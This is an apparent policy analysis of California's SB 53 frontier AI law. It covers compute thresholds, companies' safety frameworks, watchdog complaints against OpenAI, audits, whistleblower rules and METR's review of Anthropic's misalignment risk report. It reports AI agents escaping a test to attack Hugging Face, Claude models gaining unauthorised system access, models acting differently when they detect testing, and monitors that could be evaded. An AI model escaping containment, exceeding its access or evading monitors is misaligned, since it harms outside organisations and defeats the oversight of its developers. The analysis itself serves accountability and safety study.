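Training computing is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before starting. Its main weakness is that models can now perform better by using more computing to answer each question, after training has ended. Existing thresholds ignore this computing, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in one design might require only 10^24 in another that does more work per answer. The hundredfold gap is an illustration, but OpenAI's o1 had already shown the effect itself in 2024. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises the theoretical concern that, if each further increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, developers with modest resources may come close to the frontier without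 ever reaching the threshold.

Critics also complain that the threshold will cover too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which would by then be far behind the frontier. This objection is weaker against SB 53 than it was against SB 1047, because a small company with such a model would have to do little more than provide a page of basic facts and file a report if something went badly wrong.

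For the same reason, few companies are likely to limit a model's training to avoid the law. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might train only up to the threshold and so release less reliable models. Weakening an expensive product to avoid SB 53's present duties would make little commercial sense. Developers would have more reason to stay below the threshold if a later law used the same definition to impose mandatory audits.

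A minimum training cost, which SB 1047 combined with its computing threshold, has the opposite problem, because it exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, a developer could use three times the threshold amount of computing and still spend less than SB 1047's $100 million minimum.

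Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it is hard to use as the first test. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, and the developer usually runs the tests, so a company that tested less would be less likely to find capabilities that brought it under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that frontier regulation should gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear, so a law that waited for those properties would start too late. LawAI proposes using the amount of computing as an initial filter and evaluating capability afterwards.

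The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. European officials can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. That power would address Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models better than anything in SB 53, if the officials had the expertise to use it.

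Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering any developer whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount, and regulating its activities as a whole. (Ball later joined the Carnegie study's advisory group.) This would cover a well-funded lab with no sales, and it could extend a big company's safety duties to its distilled models without anyone having to count the computing operations used for each one. It would not cover a company that cheaply modified an open-weight model. It would also raise accounting questions, such as whether to include the cost of serving customers.

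The 2025 California Report raised concerns about thresholds based on the developer and advised against using training compute alone. SB 53's upper tier doesn't rely on compute alone, but it does use a developer threshold, which is revenue. Revenue is an especially poor developer threshold because it measures success in selling models, which has little to do with the ability to build dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests setting several thresholds and covering any developer that meets at least one. California's upper tier could likewise cover frontier developers with either $500 million in revenue or a comparable level of spending on AI. That would bring in well-funded labs with less revenue without adding any burden on small ones.

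### The yearly review of the definitions

The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on the three definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that only the legislature can put the recommendations into effect. On the usual legislative timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than four years after the Biden order introduced the number.

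The act requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. The department must also take advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that let a developer know its status before training or deployment, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour definitions based on computing power over those based on capability, but the third weighs against computing power, at least while developers keep their figures private.

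The act also sets a goal for each definition. "Large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" developers. This gives the department a good argument for recommending a spending test, since a lab with billions of dollars from investors is well resourced even if its sales are low. "Frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the natural recommendation is to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that a cheap model behind the frontier could still be dangerous, but this review is poorly suited to extending the law to such models.

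An earlier draft dealt with that risk more directly by requiring the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this to the European power of designation, but the Attorney General would still have needed new legislation to bring those developers under the law.

The California Department of Technology has so far published a request for comments on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It invited views on each definition, said it would review only those submitted before 1 June 2026, and warned that it might publish them under the submitters' names. It also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. That rule is sensible for a public form, but it prevented the department from using the form to collect developers' private computing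 figures, which it most needs to judge whether the threshold works. The state's register of required reports showed no recommendations filed as of August 2026.

An agency could update the definition faster than the legislature can. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes laws in which the legislature sets a general definition and an agency writes a more detailed one that it can update. California's legislators considered giving the Attorney General this kind of power but chose a yearly report instead. They kept control over who has to comply, but the definition will usually be at least a year behind the evidence.

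## How detailed published safety frameworks should be

A company that meets both thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it, but SB 53 lets the company decide how much to promise. A detailed framework is easier for the state to enforce and for outsiders to check, but it also gives the company more ways to break the law. During the act's first year, a watchdog twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and both disputes depended on how OpenAI had worded its commitments.

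### What developers must write

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that every framework must address. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the act and with European rules. The framework is much more precise on some of the ten subjects than on others.

| Subject the act lists | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards | Standards such as ISO 42001 and the federal NIST risk framework inform its approach |
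| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" measures, with no set safeguards for any tier |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it does not define |
| Outside assessment | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
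| Updates to the framework | A review every 12 months, and a list of material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, approval by several people, access logs, and outside audits against named standards |
| Response to incidents | A summary of a separate internal plan |
| Internal governance | Legal and compliance reviews, and a named company responsible for following the act |
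| Risks from internal use | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight |

OpenAI is most precise about security, where it could name existing standards. Auditors certify companies against ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, so a customer can ask to see the certificate. No equivalent standard exists for deciding when a model could help someone make a pathogen.

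The thresholds are less precise. A model reaches OpenAI's top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This description is fairly concrete, but OpenAI decides whether a model fits it through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and reaching a tier has no fixed consequence.

The framework describes a company's general practice, and the transparency report describes how the company applied it to one model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and any other steps it took to follow the framework. The act encourages developers to match industry best practice in these reports but does not require it. After a model's first release, the developer must publish a new report only when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, and its own framework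 must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI lists events that may prompt a new evaluation, such as an updated model, but gives no clear test.

No official has to approve a developer's redactions, and none automatically receives the full text. Developers also worry about disclosure. Martinez (2025), in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, and that developers often license confidential material from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. The act protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but does not mention a supplier's. Still, the act requires only summaries of assessments, and a developer can usually write one without revealing a supplier's secrets.

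### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 holds each company to its own rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston, the founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A company that has to live with its own rules has a reason to write loose ones. Here are two invented versions of the same commitment:

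- "We apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model with significant cyber capabilities."
- "Before release, we switch off the model's safeguards and have it attack 40 simulated company networks. If it takes over 10 or more without human help, we do not release it until an outside team has spent 300 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and we have fixed every weakness the team found."

The Attorney General could prove a breach of the first version only by persuading a court that the model's capabilities were significant and the safeguards inappropriate, and the company could call its own experts to disagree. The second version specifies a test, a threshold and a consequence, so the case would mostly depend on records. If the model took control of 14 networks and the outside team had worked only 180 hours by the release date, the company broke its promise.

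The company could also break the second version by accident, for instance if the team stopped after 290 hours because it had run out of ideas. The act excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. At most, good faith might reduce the penalty.

Bad publicity and other lawsuits, in which a broken promise could serve as evidence, probably give companies stronger reasons to write vague frameworks than the fine does. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that by 10 per cent. A month's delay would cost it about $4.2 million in sales, more than four times the maximum penalty for one violation. The fine therefore gives the company little reason to avoid specific promises or to keep expensive ones.

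The act sets some limit on how vague a framework can be. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework without any thresholds would presumably not comply. But a framework need only describe how the company "approaches" each subject, and a court might accept a very general description.

A company can also avoid breaking a specific promise by changing it first. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons, and no official judges whether the reasons are good. A developer could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 30 March. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime, although a court might well hold it to the still-published one.

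### Binding frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety documents, one written for regulators and one that sets out the company's own policy. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI's corresponding documents are its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework.

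OpenAI's binding framework does not require it to consult any outside assessors. Anthropic has a section on external review of its risk reports, which covers how to select the reviewers, when they do their work and what access they get, but that section is in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

OpenAI's two documents also differ in the safeguards they require. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and that this level requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top cyber tier in very similar terms but requires no particular safeguard. Forlini reports that each tier in this newer framework has its own mitigations, but OpenAI's text refers only to appropriate ones.

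OpenAI makes the firmer commitment in the document that it does not present as its SB 53 framework. One would expect this if companies write most cautiously where the state can penalise them. A more favourable explanation is that companies need somewhere to try out ambitious policies, and might publish fewer of them if each one immediately became enforceable.

The Attorney General might not have to accept the division. The act defines a framework by its content, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could fit that definition whatever the company calls it. OpenAI strengthens this argument by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices and by referring readers to the older one for details on how it governs deployment. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic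 risk applies to both documents either way.

If voluntary policies fall outside the act, companies can withdraw them without giving the state a reason. Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest safety promises when it released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company's version history did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. In a 2024 prediction quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht said companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

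### The accusations against OpenAI

The first accusation came in February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true capabilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods (Fortune, 2026). The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

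A commitment does little to restrain a release if the developer can decide what the commitment means in the same document that announces the release. OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but a clarification published months earlier would have been much more convincing.

The case also shows how strict enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but it applied the High rating anyway. The watchdog based its argument on that rating. If such caution brings legal trouble, the next developer with an uncertain result may decide that its model falls just below the threshold.

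In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, this time concerning the new Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. It had assessed them under the Preparedness Framework instead. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

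OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI committed to estimating risks in tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. For cybersecurity, a reader could reasonably infer from the "Critical" rating that Astra belongs in the top tier.

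The watchdog's case is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's framework says the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the assessments they do under their frameworks, including the results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised its assessment or, if it didn't do one, may have broken its framework. The flexible wording about tiers does not obviously excuse the omission, although OpenAI could argue that its other safety tests covered this risk.

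Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. California's Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November 2026, after agents running on experimental models escaped a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 was written to punish similar wrongs, but the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

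The choice of laws makes practical sense because SB 53 allows only a capped fine, and the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI's framework would also be an awkward basis for the case, because it covers internal use only "in some cases" and makes few specific promises about how the company contains models during testing. A company with a vague framework can still be sued, but the state then has to rely on other laws and on whatever else the company has said.

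### What more detail would cost

The usual objection to detailed frameworks is that they go out of date. Anthropic makes this argument when it asks for flexible standards that do not "lock in specific technical approaches". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because Astra had come close to the critical cyber threshold.

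But that argument applies to detail in the statute, since a company can change its own framework in a day. The Astra case also shows the value of setting a threshold in advance, because OpenAI had to say publicly that its model had reached the threshold and explain what safeguards would follow.

Security is a better reason for leaving some things out. If a developer publishes the exact questions it uses to test for knowledge of biological weapons, it tells attackers which knowledge it considers dangerous, and the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Precise descriptions of monitoring could help people, or the models themselves, evade it. These concerns apply mainly to the content of tests and safeguards. A developer can disclose that it delayed a release because the model failed a test, without publishing the test questions.

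More detail would not automatically make companies comparable either. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for regulating frontier AI, warns that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. OpenAI alone has two scales for cyber risk. Even if the state made every company use the same five levels, one company's level 3 might rest on a much harder test than another's.

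Precise rules can also lead developers to follow them mechanically instead of using good judgement. A developer that promises to act when a model takes over 10 simulated networks has no duty to act when it takes over nine, even if its engineers are alarmed by how it did so. OpenAI describes cases in which it treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A rigid scoring rule would discourage such caution. One solution is to have a bad score always trigger the safeguard, with no waivers, and to let experts trigger it despite a good score.

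### Ways to get more useful frameworks

California could start with a template that requires the same basic facts, in the same order, from every company. This would take little effort and make gaps easy to find. If OpenAI had been required to fill in a box for outside assessment, readers would have noticed at once that it had promised none. But companies can fill in a template with vague language too, and a common layout might make weak frameworks look more rigorous than they are.

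The Attorney General could also publish guidance on what the office considers a compliant framework. This would not require legislation, and it would give developers some warning before a lawsuit. However, the guidance would not bind a court, and the act's undemanding wording gives the office little to base it on.

Officials could receive fuller versions of the frameworks than the public does. Developers must already keep redacted material for five years, so delivering it to the state would add little work. Asking for it later seems less reliable, since the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of some external messages. The state would need secure storage and staff who can understand the material. Cal OES must already restrict access to the summaries about internal use, and could do the same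 for full frameworks. But fuller versions would not help if a company's framework was vague to begin with.

Requiring minimum content would address that problem more directly. Legislators considered a version of this in 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have required capability thresholds in both the safety protocol and the transparency report. Developers would also have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document their response. The final act requires thresholds only in the framework, and it requires assessment results in general terms. The earlier wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to release three models without publishing where each stood on the scale in its own framework.

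For each threshold, a revised version could require a company to state what kind of evidence it uses, who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and what the company must then do, and to publish a result for every new model. The company would still choose the threshold and the safeguard, so legislators would not have to know what a safe model looks like. They would have to accept some loss of candour, since companies might set high thresholds that their models rarely reached. But legislators could see a high threshold and compare it with a rival's or ask the company to defend it.

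This requirement would also produce more of the evidence that Singer and colleagues want from the law. A record that a model reached a stated level, that the company added a particular safeguard, and that the safeguard later failed would be far more useful than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which provides almost no evidence.

Strengthening SB 53 may be politically easier than it was in 2025. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State officials have since gone further and recommended mandatory baseline standards, which would make enforcement depend less on each company's wording. Until such standards exist, the companies' frameworks remain the only safety rules that SB 53 can enforce, and only the legislature can require them to be more specific.

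## What it takes to verify a developer's disclosures

To verify a developer's claim, someone else has to check it against evidence that the developer did not select. SB 53 requires plenty of disclosure but offers few ways to check it. In September 2026 California passed two laws to develop a profession of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The next month METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which SB 53 did not require it to do. The review showed how much a reader of the report's public version could miss.

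### What "verified" can mean

A disclosure is a company's own account of what it does. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a simulated network, but it does not show whether the company acted on the result. An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information.

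Evaluations, audits, subpoenas and whistleblowers can all help verify a disclosure. But if a company publishes the results of its own evaluation, those results are also a disclosure that needs to be verified.

Even independent checks can test very different things. Suppose a developer states in its safety framework that software monitors every AI agent its staff use and that a person reviews each alert within 24 hours.

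- Is the statement true? An auditor could compare the company's list of running agents with the monitor's records. If 12 of 300 agents ran on machines that the monitor did not cover, the statement is false, even if nobody meant to mislead.
- Did the company follow the practice it promised? The auditor could draw alerts at random and check how long each one waited for review.
- Was the practice adequate? The auditor could plant 100 examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches only 60, the company has a poor safeguard, however honestly it described the system and however promptly its staff reviewed the alerts.

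Compliance with a specific promise is often the easiest thing to check. If staff reviewed 5 per cent of alerts late, the probability that a random sample of n alerts contains no late ones is about

0.95^n,

which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. An auditor could get through 59 alerts in a day or two. Catching a failure that affects one alert in 1,000, with the same confidence, would take a sample of about 3,000. Both figures assume that the auditor draws the sample. If the company chooses which 59 alerts to hand over, the exercise proves very little.

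An auditor has to judge whether a practice is adequate, because there is no formula for it, and another competent auditor might disagree. For example, a monitor that catches 60 per cent of planted misbehaviour might be adequate for a weak model but far from adequate for a strong one, and real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the planted kind.

### What SB 53 provides

SB 53 addresses truth by banning materially false or misleading statements, and compliance by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. It does much less about adequacy. Under the act's text, a large developer could apparently satisfy the requirement to summarise outside evaluators' involvement by saying there was none. If outsiders did take part, the act does not expressly require the company to name them, publish their findings or list what it refused to show them.

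The ban on false statements, with its good-faith exception, is also better suited to catching lies than mistakes. Mistakes matter too, because they can leave a disclosure incomplete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

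Nothing in that account suggests Anthropic was dishonest in July, so the threat of a penalty for lying would probably not have helped. The company found the gap because it had to prepare its records for an outsider. Routine access can therefore be useful even when nobody suspects the developer of wrongdoing.

SB 53 does not provide for routine access, so the state has to rely largely on tips and media reports, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The Attorney General's office therefore needs people who can understand a technical tip, such as an employee's report that a model has evaded its developer's control, and test whether it is true. The office has announced it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. That is a sensible start, but one expert could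 not examine many such reports in depth.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

Employees are often the only people who can compare a company's public statements with what happens inside it, so the act's whistleblower provisions are important for verifying disclosures. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but late amendments limited protection to employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

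In an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Jason Winshell collected criticism from groups that had supported the early drafts. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope a threat to transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular problem would cause enough damage to qualify.

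Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if more people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. Senator Wiener called the provisions "a very bold new step" because they protect reports about dangerous practices that may not break any law. He could not recall the reasons for the late amendments.

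Gandhi's point about trade secrets is not very convincing. The act protects only reports to officials and certain colleagues, and it exempts reports to the state from public records requests. Extending those protections to more people would not have given them a right to publish trade secrets. His worry about the number of complaints is more reasonable, because few officials could investigate them.

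"Trust but Verify" goes too far when it describes the act as mostly protecting employees only after harm has occurred. A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger before anyone is hurt, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, which is much less than proof. The study bases its description on the fact that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that list only determines which employees the act covers.

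Employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions also have more protection than the criticism implies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer on a product team is therefore protected when telling the authorities that the company broke its framework or failed to report an incident, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

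The exclusion of outside contractors and evaluators is a more serious problem, because they are among the people best placed to compare published test results with the actual ones. Suppose a company tests a model for its ability to help make a pathogen, gets an alarming result and leaves it out of the transparency report. An employee who reports the omission is protected, but a contractor who ran the test probably is not, unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee. LawAI points out that frontier companies often rely on contractors for safety testing, and that the act does not protect the organisations that carry out evaluations either.

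The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop.

### The two audit laws of September 2026

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets rules for their work. The table draws on the statutory texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

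| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No |
| Must an auditor take part? | No, designation is optional | Yes, to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline for the state | Application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| What the auditor sends the state | A yearly report on its methods, governance and funding | Its contact details, qualifications and operating procedure |
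| What happens to a bad auditor | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a large developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify, because state law requires the developer to follow it. A broader review of whether a model is dangerous might not qualify.

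Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the company a signed report on the scope of the audit, its results, any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The report must also describe material gaps in the information or access the auditor had. These are good requirements, but the law requires the auditor to send the report only to the company, which already knows what information and access it withheld. The yearly reports under SB 813 go to the agency and the legislature, but they need not include the assessing organisation's findings on individual models.

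A more ambitious version of SB 813, from June 2026, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that go well beyond it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Verification organisations would have judged systems against the higher standard. The final law removed the commission and left the agency to decide who is competent to assess a model, without defining a safe model. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0.

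Legislators also changed what a developer would gain from an audit. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill gave a developer with a certified model a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury, so the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

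Dropping the presumption was probably right, because the presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier and made it harder for people injured after a careless certification to win in court. But developers now have less reason to volunteer for an audit. A registered auditor must list a company's deficiencies and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a developer might reasonably fear that an audit will produce evidence for the other side in a lawsuit. A favourable audit may still help with customers, insurers or a jury.

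The timetable is slow. The state is working to set the criteria that designated organisations must meet by May 2027, ahead of the statutory deadline. If it took until that deadline and designated the first organisation in January 2028, that organisation's first yearly report would arrive in January 2029 at the earliest.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The right-hand column below illustrates the levels with the monitoring example.

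| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Can anyone do it now? | Checking the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, but heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes, it is the best of current practice | Test the monitor on one model and accept the company's account of where it runs |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Also read internal records and interview the staff who handle alerts |
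| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet | Trace alerts through the original logs of every relevant system |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet | Also establish that nobody altered the logs or hid a system |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. An auditor might need information about models' internal workings, training processes and the allocation of computing power, as well as governance records and interviews with staff. Companies understandably worry about leaks, so the most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, working on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents too sensitive to share directly.

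A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, which could be that the company is unsafe. This would be easy to misunderstand if a developer advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without mentioning what the auditor found.

Even AAL-4, which addresses deception by the company, would leave a problem that financial auditors do not face, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An honest company could therefore give an auditor everything it has and still misinform them about the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its own assessment and warns that it may be more common than the company believes.

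Audits also go out of date, because a developer may change a model, its safeguards or the software around it within weeks. A yearly audit alone would be a poor fit for a company that releases several models a year. Under the proposal, each finding would come with conditions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily.

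The proposal has nearly 50 authors. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and another works for Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. They know the practical problems well, but some of their employers would gain influence or business if auditing spread. That is a reason to look closely at the recommendations about who oversees the auditors, but it does not undermine the basic distinction between levels of access.

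### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims. It claimed, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from their developer, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern what would happen if that were wrong. Anthropic considered its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment that it did not know about.

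METR's staff assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

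METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This difference matters more than the agreement because good safeguards might keep protecting people as models improve, while limited capabilities will not. If METR is right, a finding of low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from a much stronger model the following spring.

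Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety, even if it is correct, when the method would have produced the same result with the danger present.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring for its claim that it would probably stop a misaligned model before a catastrophe. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in an important part of the argument, even if every published sentence was accurate.

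Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the case shows a weakness in SB 53, which doesn't require a developer justifying a redaction to say whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried. METR could disclose that without revealing the examples, and a rule requiring outside reviewers to do so would reveal very little of what developers want to keep secret.

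In its review, METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence adequately supported its conclusion. By comparing the two versions, it could also tell where the public one gave too favourable an impression. But METR could not establish that the report was accurate just by reading it. If Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts, as it did in July, the reviewers would have had no independent way of finding out. They also did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its SB 53 framework.

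METR's other reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of a review can vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February 2026 report, the second of which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It also included an appendix on how the two versions differed, so readers can see what changed during METR's discussions with Anthropic.

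The terms improved again in November, when METR reviewed a different section of the August report, on the automation of AI research. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so greater access may not explain why METR disagreed on such a specific point in the second. But a reviewer who sees the underlying data can much more easily dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold.

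### Independence, pay and access

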